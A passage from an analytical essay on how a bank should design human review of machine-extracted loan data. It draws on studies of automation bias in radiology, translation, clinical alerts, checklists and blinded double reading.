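Part of the effect may be involuntary. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, report that people's attention is still drawn to marks on an image after they are told to ignore them. A coloured flag on a review screen is likely to have the same effect.

### Three radiologists, with and without boxes

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for every term in the break-even condition. Three radiologists read 180 chest x-rays, 120 of which showed a lesion. In the first session, boxes supposedly from AI surrounded 96 of the 120 lesions. The other 24 had no box or a box in the wrong place. At least two weeks later, the radiologists read the same images without boxes. The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

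| | Lesions with a correct box (96): found without boxes, with boxes | Other lesions (24): found without boxes, with boxes | All lesions (120): found without boxes, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 67, 80 | 14, 17 | 81, 97 |
| Radiologist 2 | 79, 95 | 16, 2 | 95, 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 61, 82 | 11, 13 | 72, 95 |

All three radiologists found more of the correctly boxed lesions when they were shown the boxes. Only Radiologist 2 found fewer of the other lesions, 2 with boxes compared with 16 without. Because the boxes covered 80% of the lesions, this radiologist still found slightly more overall with boxes. If the boxes had covered only half, the same detection rates would have given 54% with boxes and 74% without.

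An average over the three would have hidden this, because together they found 57% of the lesions without a correct box when unaided and 44% when they could see the boxes, which looks like a moderate loss shared by everyone. A bank that tests its flags should therefore look at each reviewer's results on unflagged errors separately.

The boxes also brought the radiologists' accuracy close to that of the supposed AI, which had found 80% of the lesions and cleared 80% of the healthy images. With boxes, the three radiologists found 79% to 81% of the lesions and correctly cleared 77% to 87% of the healthy images. Without them, they found 60% to 79% of the lesions and cleared 63% to 97% of the healthy images. Two of the three raised more false alarms with the boxes than without.

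The study was a pilot with only 24 images per person. Everyone saw the boxes in the first session, so practice may have affected the second.

Eye-tracking studies conflict on whether marks narrow the search. On images where the box was correct, Matsumoto's radiologists looked at about ten percentage points more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer when they could see the box. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI that gave suspicious regions a score from 1 to 100. According to a summary by France's Institut national du cancer, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast with AI and 11.1% without, and they spent longer on the lesions with AI. Their accuracy also improved.

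Looking at less of the image did no overall harm in that study, but half of the mammograms contained a cancer. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, whose group did the baggage experiments on rare targets, called the improvement modest and wanted a test at the much lower rate of cancer found in ordinary screening. The error rate in a bank's files is closer to that lower rate than to the rate of cancer in the study.

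### Highlighting uncertain words for translators

Checking a machine translation is closer to data review, since the person compares the machine's text with its source and corrects it. Sarti and colleagues had 24 professional translators correct machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English, 12 working into Italian and 12 into Dutch. Each language had four groups of three translators. One group saw no highlights, and the others saw highlights on words the model was uncertain about, words flagged by software trained to spot errors, or words that at least two of three other translators had changed.

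Sarti and colleagues then looked at what the translators without highlights had changed in the same passages. We can therefore calculate how much of the text people changed inside and outside those passages, both with and without visible highlights.

| Language and type of highlight | Text changed in highlighted passages: highlights hidden, shown | Text changed elsewhere: highlights hidden, shown |
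|---|---|---|
| Italian, model uncertainty | 11%, 25% | 4%, 11% |
| Italian, other translators' changes | 18%, 37% | 3%, 8% |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 22%, 20% | 12%, 8% |
| Dutch, other translators' changes | 28%, 26% | 11%, 6% |

The Dutch results fit half of the hypothesis. Highlights made almost no difference to the highlighted passages, but translators who saw them changed the remaining text less, by a third to nearly a half. Italian translators who saw highlights changed more text everywhere, which contradicts the hypothesis. With three translators in each group, either pattern could come from personal habits. A change also doesn't necessarily correct an error, so the Dutch translators who saw highlights may only have made fewer changes of style.

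The researchers also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and negated statements, which are a better test because they are definitely wrong. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without them. The uncertainty method highlighted all 13, and the other two types of highlight covered most of them. The 16% to 20% figure is for all the planted errors together, so we can't tell from it whether translators became worse at finding the ones that weren't highlighted.

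The uncertainty highlights covered all the planted errors but only 31% to 37% of the text that people working without highlights chose to change. This may be because many of those changes were matters of taste, or because the model's uncertainty is much better at locating blatant mistakes than subtle ones. A bank that measures s by planting swapped digits could therefore overestimate s for its real errors.

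Most translators said the highlights had not influenced their work or helped them find errors they would have missed. One called them "more of an eye distraction". Some said that after noticing errors the highlights had missed, they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. People who stop trusting flags may therefore go back to careful checking.

Highlights didn't make translators consistently faster either. Two-thirds of translators with highlights were slower on medical texts than they were later without them, while two-thirds were faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues also cite code-review experiments by Vasconcelos and others as evidence that too much information on the screen can overload people.

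### Labels that let reviewers skip a field

The Portuguese government has applied a similar idea to documents. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that repays citizens for energy-saving home improvements and has about 80,000 applications, each with eleven documents. A vision-language model reads details such as the invoice total from the documents. Software compares them with what the applicant typed on the form and labels each item "No Verification Needed" if the two match or "Manual Check" if they don't.

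The labels depend on comparing two entries made separately, as in blind re-keying with the applicant as one of the keyers, and not on a confidence score. This should give a much higher s than the model's own confidence would. A high s is necessary because a reviewer who follows the labels doesn't check the matching items, so she catches none of the errors in them. With the invented rates used above, the labels would have to cover at least 67% of errors to do more good than harm.

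In a test on 200 samples, reviewers could skip about 76% of the checks. Marques and colleagues report that 88% of the system's outputs were accurate and that serious errors, including false matches, were rare. Reviewers became about 20% more productive once the system was in use. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%, which Marques and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers made fewer mistakes. But an applicant who receives money by mistake has no reason to appeal, so the appeal rate doesn't measure the errors that wrong "No Verification Needed" labels would cause.

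### How to show a score

A numeric score gives the most information, but the reviewer has to interpret it. In the table of calibrated scores, the fields between 0.90 and 0.99 average 0.96, which looks safe, but they contain 136 of the 500 errors. She would also have to weigh fifty scores in every file. Li and colleagues left scores out of EndoExtract because of this kind of burden.

The evidence is against a bank replacing the number with a colour on every field, such as green for high scores and red for low ones. Patterson and Kunar ran four experiments with 152 students, who each looked for cancer in 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed one. Messages beside the images gave the software's results, which were right for 20 of the 30 cancers. In two experiments a message appeared only when the software flagged a possible cancer. In the other two every image had a message, including "Cancer Absent"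 or "Cancer Not Likely". Students missed more cancers when every image had a message, and their answers followed the software more closely.

A green field, like a "Cancer Absent" message, gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking, and an unmarked field doesn't. A bank that marks fields at all should therefore mark only the doubtful ones. In Patterson and Kunar's experiments, students missed the fewest cancers when the message appeared only on suspicious images and was definite ("Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely"). All four groups saw messages, so the experiments can compare displays but can't show whether any of them is better than showing no messages.

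What people know about the software also affects how much they rely on its flags. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people relied on the marks less when the researchers described the software as less accurate. The radiologists in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* allowed for the false-alarm rate when the software reported a cancer but not when it cleared the image, which is reasonable because that rate has little bearing on a cleared image. Reviewers of unflagged fields need to know instead what share of all errors have no flag, and a bank that shows flags should tell them.

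The screen could also hide the flags until the reviewer has checked every field. US rules already require radiologists to read a mammogram before they see the software's marks. Kunar compared this order with showing the marks from the start. Twenty students searched 1,000 mammograms in each condition, and 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer. The students missed 21% of the cancers when the marks appeared after they had answered and 29% when the marks appeared from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms.

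Showing the marks later helped most when they were in the wrong place. When the marks were right, students did slightly worse seeing them later, missing 11% of the cancers compared with 6% when they saw the marks from the start, probably because some had already made up their minds. They also spent only about half a second on the second look. A bank would have to make sure that reviewers reopened the document for a flagged field instead of confirming their first answer.

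In Kunar's other experiment, students could choose to see the marks after answering, and did so on only 34% of the images. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared automatically (32% compared with 26%), but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

| Display | Evidence | Likely effect on errors in unflagged fields |
|---|---|---|
| Number on every field | Accuracy improved for radiologists whose AI gave scores from 1 to 100, though they looked at less of the image | Reviewers may treat a high number as a reason not to check |
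| Colour or label on every field | Patterson and Kunar's students missed more cancers than with warnings alone | Worst, because a green field discourages checking |
| Flag on doubtful fields only | Fewer misses than with a label on every image, but large losses for one of Matsumoto's radiologists | Depends on the reviewer |
| No scores | Alberdi's readers found more cancers without the software, in a test where it often failed | None, but reviewers also lose help with the flagged errors |
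| Flags after the reviewer's answer | Kunar's students missed fewer cancers than with marks from the start | Smallest of the displays that use scores |

Even delayed flags could weaken the first check. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and others in which people looked at less of a mammogram if they knew that the software's marks would follow. A reviewer who expects the flags to catch her mistakes may likewise look at less of the payslip. The extra step would add little work, since the invented bank has only 680 fields below 0.90 among 1,000 files, fewer than one per file.

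## Does making reviewers attest to every field make them check it?

Flagging some fields can lead a reviewer to neglect the rest, so a bank may require her to attest to all fifty, whatever their scores. Review screens use several forms of attestation, but she can complete all of them without opening the payslip.

| Form | What the reviewer must do | Quickest way through without reading |
|---|---|---|
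| One button for the page | Click "all fields checked" | One click |
| Tick per field | Tick fifty boxes | Tick down the column |
| Forced cursor stop | Move through every field before submitting | Press Tab fifty times |
| Minimum time | Wait until the confirm button works | Look at something else |
| Typed initials | Type her initials beside each field | Type the same two letters |
| Typed reason | Write why she accepted or changed the value | Paste "matches document" |

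Banks ask for attestation because they want reviewers to look at each value and want a record of who is answerable for it. The record is useful even if the reviewer didn't look. When a wrong income turns up in a loan file, the bank can find out who accepted it and recheck that reviewer's other files. At OCBC, where regulation requires analysts to confirm or correct every value, such a log would also show that someone had completed the step, though not that they had read the document.

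### What a tick is evidence of

A tick is evidence of reading only if people who haven't read the document are less likely to tick. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

odds that she read it, given a tick = odds before × P(tick if she read it) / P(tick if she didn't).

Suppose reviewers read the payslip for 60% of fields. If they can't submit a file until every box has a tick, they will tick each field whether or not they read the payslip for it. The chance that a reviewer read the payslip for a ticked field is then still 60%, so compulsory ticks lose any information that optional ticks might have given about which fields were checked.

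Ticking a field also takes the same time whether or not the reviewer looked at the value, while correcting it takes longer. In the emissions experiment, that extra time made people reject fewer values. At one second each, the hypothetical bank's 50,000 daily ticks take almost 14 hours of staff time, and reviewers with a daily target may make up that time by reading less.

In *The Effect Of Interface Type On Visual Error Checking Behavior*, Wiseman, Borghouts and colleagues tracked the eyes of 22 people as they copied numbers such as 44.76 and pressed a key to confirm each one. Between the last keystroke and the confirmation, people looked at neither the original nor their own entry in 75% of cases, and at both in 21%. Some of the time they were also playing Tetris, but even without the game they looked at neither in 68% of cases. The confirming keypress was the same either way, so it didn't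 show whether they had looked. They may have checked as they typed, which a reviewer with a pre-filled value can't do, so she has more reason to look.

### Confirming one number at a time

The closest thing to a direct test of per-field attestation is *Now Check Your Input* (Gould, Cox and colleagues, 2016), in which 33 students each copied 240 six-digit numbers. After each number, the software moved the student's entry to a second box with an instruction to check it, and the student pressed Confirm. For 16 of the numbers, the software secretly swapped two of the middle digits as it moved them. Some students could confirm at once, while others had to wait three or six seconds before the button worked.

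| Wait before Confirm worked | Swapped digits corrected | Students' own typing errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 30 of 64 |
| 3 seconds | 62% | 50 of 59 |
| 6 seconds | 65% | 60 of 78 |

The students who didn't have to wait did what a tick per field requires, but they missed two-thirds of the swapped digits. Wiseman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people told to double-check their numbers missed 64% of the errors. Neither experiment had a group that confirmed a whole page at once, so they can't show whether a tick per field is better than a single button. They suggest that a reviewer can attest to every field and still miss most misread digits.

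A three-second wait nearly doubled the detection rate, and doubling the wait added little. Gould and colleagues then repeated the task online with 195 people and waits of up to ten seconds. Longer waits still helped, but much less. Participants caught about half of the planted errors overall, though 49 people caught none and 37 caught all eight.

During the waits, 91 of the online participants switched to another window, 880 times in all, and the software couldn't detect anyone who picked up a phone. Longer waits led to more switching and more frustration. None of the students in the laboratory switched windows during a wait. A reviewer who works from home is probably more like the online group.

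A three-second wait on every field would take 42 hours of staff time a day at the invented bank. If detection rose from 34% to 62%, as in the laboratory, reviewers would catch 140 more of the 500 errors, or one for every 18 minutes or so of waiting. Limiting the wait to the five fields that matter most to the lending decision would cut the time to about four hours a day. But the students in the laboratory had the correct number on the screen next to their own. Three seconds isn't long enough to find net profit in 81 pages of accounts, and a reviewer who already spends ten seconds on a field wouldn't notice the wait.

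### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospitals have long used screens that make professionals respond before they can continue. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with another, the software makes the doctor either change the order or override an alert. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that 92,272 orders at one hospital produced 7,098 alerts, and doctors overrode 92% of them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, reports override rates of 49% to 96% for this type of alert.

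A doctor may have a good reason to override an alert and prescribe both drugs. But according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians who see many false alerts may begin to override them automatically and miss one that could prevent harm. Requiring a tick for every field creates the same conditions, because nearly all the values are already right.

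Doctors pay more attention to alerts that are rarer and more relevant. The same review describes a medical centre where staff averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system to give 75% fewer alerts, and doctors accepted it more readily.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a much narrower alert, for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% when the record showed earlier use of such a painkiller and 4% (37 of 949) when it didn't, so they were evidently considering the patient rather than dismissing the alert automatically.

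A bank could apply this by asking reviewers to attest to only a few fields, such as income and total debts. Reviewers would then probably pay less attention to the other fields, as they may with confidence flags. But the bank would choose which fields need attestation by how much an error in them would matter, so the less-checked fields would at least be less important.

### Surgical checklists in Ontario

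Staff who complete a checklist attest that they have carried out each step. In a 2009 study of the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist, after hospitals introduced it, complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of operations and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. The Canadian province of Ontario then required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted the checklists, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. From mid-2010, the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

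Lucian Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote an editorial accompanying the study. The Hospitalist summarized his objection in the title *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. If staff ticked the boxes without going through the steps, the Ontario figures show the effect of the paperwork, not the checklist.

Urbach and colleagues also thought poor adherence might explain their result. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for those patients. They add that much of this difference probably reflects which operations got a full checklist rather than its effect. Their own data do not rule out a modest benefit, since they are consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase.

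The Ontario study shows that checklists can be completed 98% of the time without measurable improvement, so a full set of ticks is poor evidence that a bank's control works. The study doesn't prove that checklists fail.

### When the second nurse already knows the answer

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before giving it to a patient. In an independent check, each nurse works out separately what the patient should get. In a primed check, one tells the other what to look for, such as the name of the drug. Primed checking is therefore similar to confirm-or-correct review.

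In 2016, researchers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these and set out the steps. The nurses did an independent check for 36 doses (1%) and a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%). The other 231 had an incomplete check or none. Errors, which included any departure from the order or from hospital policy, were about equally common with double checks (72 per 100 doses) and without them (71). Checks took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average.

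The hospital's high compliance rate was for a different check from the one it had asked for. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes more generally that a record of a completed double check doesn't mean the second nurse checked independently. Researchers often don't know either. In another review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, only three studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from other checks.

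Double checks did seem to help when they were optional. The error rate was then 29 per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for one, perhaps because they were unsure. Nurses may check more carefully when they have a doubt than when the check is compulsory, although those who asked for one may also have been more careful in general.

Independent checks were too rare in Sydney to evaluate, but *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) later tested them by having 82 nurses give simulated doses that contained planted errors. Independent double checks caught 77.7% of the errors and single checks caught 66.3%. Only nurses with at least five years' experience did better with double checks, catching 82.5% of errors compared with 63.2% with single checks. Less experienced nurses caught 67.0% with double checks and 73.0%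 with single checks, a difference that could be due to chance.

The newer nurses also caught more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. When a bank adds a second signature to each file, the first reviewer may also catch fewer errors if they rely on the second.

Some researchers now want hospitals to stop requiring double checks. Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* cites an evaluation that followed 4,417 children for 40 months after a hospital stopped requiring them for high-risk drugs and found no increase in errors or deaths. The article is an opinion piece, and serious drug errors are rare enough that a small increase would be hard to detect.

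### A click compared with retyping

The best evidence on whether a click is enough comes from research on doctors ordering drugs or tests for the wrong patient, often because they have the wrong record open. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 4,028 doctors and other staff to three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one group saw the patient's name, gender and age and confirmed them with a single click, another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open, and the third had no extra step.

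The click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16%, and retyping reduced them by 40%. A compulsory click therefore helps, but an action that requires the patient's details helps much more. Retyping was also fairly quick. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that it took 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial. At the hospital studied in that paper, it took 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 seconds for staff who were used to it.

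Adelman and colleagues counted an error when someone cancelled an order within ten minutes and then placed it for a different patient. Interviews confirmed that 170 of 223 such cases were real mistakes. The method misses wrong-patient orders that nobody noticed, and unnoticed wrong values are the ones a bank worries about most.

*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a step between the two. Doctors in five emergency departments had to confirm the patient's identity in a box that stayed on the screen for at least 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% and were still 24.8% below the old rate two years later, so the effect faded only a little as doctors got used to the box. Preventing one error took an hour and a half of doctors' time, or roughly 1,300 boxes at an average of 4.2 seconds each. The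 study wasn't randomised, so its 30% isn't directly comparable with Adelman's figures.

Extraction errors are much more common than wrong-patient orders. Columbia University puts wrong-patient orders at 58 per 100,000, while the invented bank has 1,000 wrong values per 100,000. If a step that takes a few seconds worked as well on loan files, it would catch far more errors per hour there.

### Forcing people to think about a suggestion

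Designers of AI systems have tried similar steps, called cognitive forcing functions, to make people think before accepting a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three of them. People had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. As a group, these steps reduced overreliance on the AI significantly more than showing an explanation with each suggestion did.

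People trusted and liked the systems less when the design improved their performance, much as Gould's online participants resented the waits. A bank that chooses its review screen by asking reviewers which they prefer may therefore choose the one that lets the most errors through. The forcing functions also mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, so the reviewers most inclined to skim may gain the least.

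### Steps that need the document

A bank could replace the tick with a task that the reviewer can't complete without reading the document, such as typing the last four digits of the value or clicking on it in the image of the payslip. The software would have to hide the extracted value and any highlighting of its source until she has finished. Otherwise, she could copy the digits from the net pay field or click on the highlight.

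The form could also ask reviewers for a related number. In the double-checking experiment that Wiseman and colleagues cite, the software caught every error when people typed an extra value that had to agree with the others. On the payslip, the reviewer could type the total deductions, 737.50, and software could check that gross pay minus deductions equals net pay.

The table applies these tasks to two errors from the invented payslip. Its entries are inferred from how each task works, because none of these experiments used loan documents.

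| Task | Net pay misread as 3,412.80 | Gross pay in the net pay field |
|---|---|---|
| Tick the field | Caught only if she compares the digits | Caught only if she reads the label |
| Type the last four digits, value visible | She can copy the wrong digits | She can copy the wrong digits |
| Type the last four digits, value hidden | Caught | Caught |
| Click on the value in the image, value visible | Caught only if she compares the digits | She may look for 4,150.00 and click on it |
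| Click on the value in the image, value hidden | Missed, because the machine used the right place | Caught |
| Type the deductions | Caught | Caught |

Typing four hidden digits is a short form of blind re-keying, and it would miss an error in the first digits of a long number. None of the tasks would reliably catch a one-off bonus counted as regular income if the reviewer doesn't know the rule. For that field, the screen could prompt her to type the amount of any bonus on the payslip, which would make her look for one.

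Reviewers will also look for ways around steps that slow them down. Four of Gould's participants found that they could skip the check by typing one digit in the first box and the other five in the checking box. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, report that hospital staff sometimes scan a copy of a patient's barcode wristband away from the bedside, so the software records an identity check that nobody made.

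The same guidance used to recommend that hospitals let staff open only one patient record at a time. Weatherford and colleagues removed the advice after a randomised trial and other studies found that the limit didn't reduce wrong-patient errors. The limit had also led some staff to borrow colleagues' log-ins, so the record no longer showed who had placed the order. If a bank's attestation step is too slow, its reviewers may do the same, and the bank would then lose its record of who is answerable.

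## Can a review combine blind entry and pre-filled values?

A bank can combine the two methods in one file. It can leave some of the fifty fields empty and pre-fill the rest, or hide an extracted value until the reviewer has typed her own answer.

### Four mixed designs

In the simplest combination, the reviewer types a few critical fields blind and confirms the rest. The bank might choose income, total debts and three others. For these five, the screen shows the document and an empty box, with no highlighting. Any mismatch with the machine's value goes to an adjudicator, who can see the two entries unlabelled and in random order to hide which is the machine's. The reviewer should type the blind fields before seeing the other 45, because those can reveal the answers. If the screen already shows gross pay of 4,150.00 and deductions of 737.50, she can calculate net pay without reading it, and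 any mistake in those two figures will carry over into her entry.

The software could instead pick the blind fields at random, perhaps one in ten, and settle mismatches in the same way. The reviewer can see which fields are empty when she opens the file, so they give her little reason to check the filled ones more carefully.

In answer-first review, every box starts empty and the reviewer enters a value. If her entry matches the machine's, she never sees the machine's value. If it doesn't, the screen shows her that value and she decides which is right. The bank doesn't have to pay an adjudicator, but the person who settles the disagreement has already given an answer and knows which entry is the machine's.

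The bank can also use confidence scores and leave a box empty only when the machine's score is low. The reviewer then types few fields, but still sees a pre-filled value for every error with a high score. At the invented bank, 228 of the day's 500 errors have high scores, even though the scores are calibrated. Leaving the entries unlabelled also hides less from the adjudicator here, because she knows that every field that reaches her had a low score.

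The table compares these designs at the invented bank. It assumes that reviewers catch 60% of errors when they confirm values and 88% when they type them blind, that blind typing takes three extra seconds per field, and that the critical fields are wrong as often as the others. The table leaves out answer-first review because its result depends on how often reviewers replace their own answer with the machine's.

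| Design | Fields typed blind per day | Extra staff time per day | Wrong values caught, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm everything | 0 | None | 300 |
| Five critical fields blind, the rest confirmed | 5,000 | 4.2 hours | 314 |
| A random tenth blind, the rest confirmed | 5,000 | 4.2 hours | 314 |
| Scores below 0.90 blind, the rest confirmed | 680 | 34 minutes | 376 |
| Scores below 0.90 blind, the rest accepted unseen | 680 | Less than confirming everything | 239 |
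| Everything blind, with an adjudicator | 50,000 | 41.7 hours | 440 |

The critical-field and random designs catch the same number of errors, but the critical-field design catches them in the fields where they do the most damage. The estimate of 376 errors caught is probably too high. A smudge that makes the machine misread a value can make the keyer misread it too, and reviewers may check the high-confidence fields less carefully. If they caught only 20% of the errors in those fields, the total would be 285, fewer than confirming everything would catch.

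A lender may also already have a blind entry, because the applicant has usually written her income on the application form. Portugal's reimbursement scheme relies on this kind of comparison. Marques and colleagues report that some of its reviewers lost confidence in the system after they encountered errors, most of them minor or false alerts. A lender that tries this should make sure that its software treats 3412.5 and 3,412.50 as the same amount.

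### Blinded second reading of mammograms

Breast screening provides the largest real-world comparison of blind and non-blind checking. In many European countries two people read every mammogram, and the second may or may not see the first reader's decision. Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity* (2015), using 87,487 mammograms taken over two years in the south of the Netherlands. The clinics alternated between the arrangements monthly and recalled a woman for tests if either reader wanted it.

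Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, made the same comparison for 1.1 million women in England. A third reader or a group settled disagreements, as an adjudicator would.

| | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, not blinded | England, blinded | England, not blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled, per 1,000 | 33 | 28 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
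| Share of all cancers found at screening | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

The last row gives the share of cancers that screening caught, counting as missed any that came to light in the next two years in the Netherlands or three in England. In the Netherlands, blinding raised this share by seven percentage points and led to about four more recalls per 1,000 women. The difference in the number of cancers found at screening could be due to chance, but the difference in the share is unlikely to be.

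In England, blinding the second reader was associated with fewer recalls but did not clearly increase the number of cancers found. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if blinded and 33.0% if not. Cooper and colleagues conclude that second readers who could see a recall sometimes copied it, so the case never reached the people who might have overturned it. When the first reader had cleared a woman, seeing that decision did not affect the second reader's decision.

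The English evidence is weaker because most centres always used the same arrangement, so differences between centres could explain the results. First readers also recalled slightly fewer women where the second reader was blinded, which can't be an effect of seeing another reader's decision because they read first. Differences between clinics are an unlikely explanation for the Dutch results because the clinics switched arrangements every month.

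Blinding produces more disagreements, and its value depends on how well someone settles them. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues had a third radiologist retrospectively review Dutch cases where only one reader had recalled the woman, on weak suspicion. Under blinded reading, accepting the third radiologist's decisions would have cut recalls from 34 to 28 per 1,000 and cancers found from 7.5 to 7.3 per 1,000, a loss that could be due to chance. Non-blinded reading without a third radiologist also recalled 28 women per 1,000 but found only 6.6 cancers. Blinded reading with an adjudicator seems to find more cancers for the same number of recalls.

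A blinded second reader still adds a lot of work. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms. Second readers found another 82 by recalling 612 more women, or about seven and a half recalls for each extra cancer. A mismatch on a payslip takes much less work to resolve, because the adjudicator only has to look at the page again.

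### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

Several recent experiments have tested whether people handle an AI's suggestion better if they give their own answer first. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. The trainees read about classroom problems and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

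| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Copied the AI's wrong answer in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |

Unlike the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, this one included a comparison group without AI. Trainees who saw a wrong recommendation before answering did worse than those without AI, so the recommendation itself harmed their performance. Those who answered before seeing it did about as well as those without AI.

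The one-point difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. If it were real, it would outweigh the gain in overall accuracy whenever fewer than about 6% of the recommendations were wrong, because correct recommendations would be far more common. A bank could accept that trade, since false corrections do it less harm than misses.

Professionals may change their minds less. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 x-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their findings before seeing the AI's output agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so the group that saw its output from the start did slightly better overall. Answering first did not take longer.

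The radiologists who answered first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. A bank's software should therefore send every mismatch to an adjudicator rather than leave that choice to reviewers.

The strongest evidence against answering first comes from a randomised trial of doctors working on difficult diagnoses. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up for joint diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% when they saw it second, and 75% with ordinary reference sources. The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The AI alone did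 at least as well as the doctors who used it, so they had more to gain than lose from its suggestions. The same may be true of a reviewer checking long company accounts.

The trial also found that the doctor's diagnoses influenced the AI's. The AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. A bank that asks a model to re-read a disputed field should therefore keep the reviewer's entry out of the model's instructions.

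People who answer first may still abandon a right answer when they see a different one. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images and then saw an AI's diagnosis. They switched to it in 79% of disagreements and were usually right to do so. Over 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. But the reported counts imply that when a clinician was right and the AI disagreed, the clinician ended up wrong at least 28% of the time. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy on x-rays rose by 13.4 points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback, with a drop of 9.6 points among students.

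If the invented bank's reviewers gave up right answers 28% of the time, answer-first review would catch about 317 errors instead of 440, hardly more than the 300 caught by confirming everything. This probably overstates the loss for payslips, because the reviewer can check the printed number again. She also has less reason to defer than the ear clinicians did, because the bank's machine is wrong in most mismatches. Even so, the estimate shows how much the benefit of blind entry depends on who settles disagreements.

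In *End-to-End Crowdsourcing Approach for Unbiased High-Quality Transcription of Speech*, Levit and Chang have people transcribe a recording without help, then have judges choose among the different versions. They do this to keep the speech recogniser's output from influencing the transcript.

### Limits on changing the first answer

Forensic examiners have a similar problem when they compare a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's fingerprint. If an examiner has already seen the suspect's print, she may find the same features in a blurred mark. Under sequential unmasking, she examines the mark and writes down what she sees before seeing the suspect's print. She can then revise her notes freely, provided that she records the changes.

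Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues argue in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015) that a record makes biased changes visible but doesn't prevent them. They cite an FBI study of an erroneous identification in which the examiner had substantially revised the notes after seeing the suspect's print. Forbidding all changes would go too far, because the suspect's print can also reveal a real oversight. Under their proposal, linear sequential unmasking, a laboratory limits changes by capping their number, allowing examiners to add features but not remove them, or basing the limit on how confident the examiner was at first.

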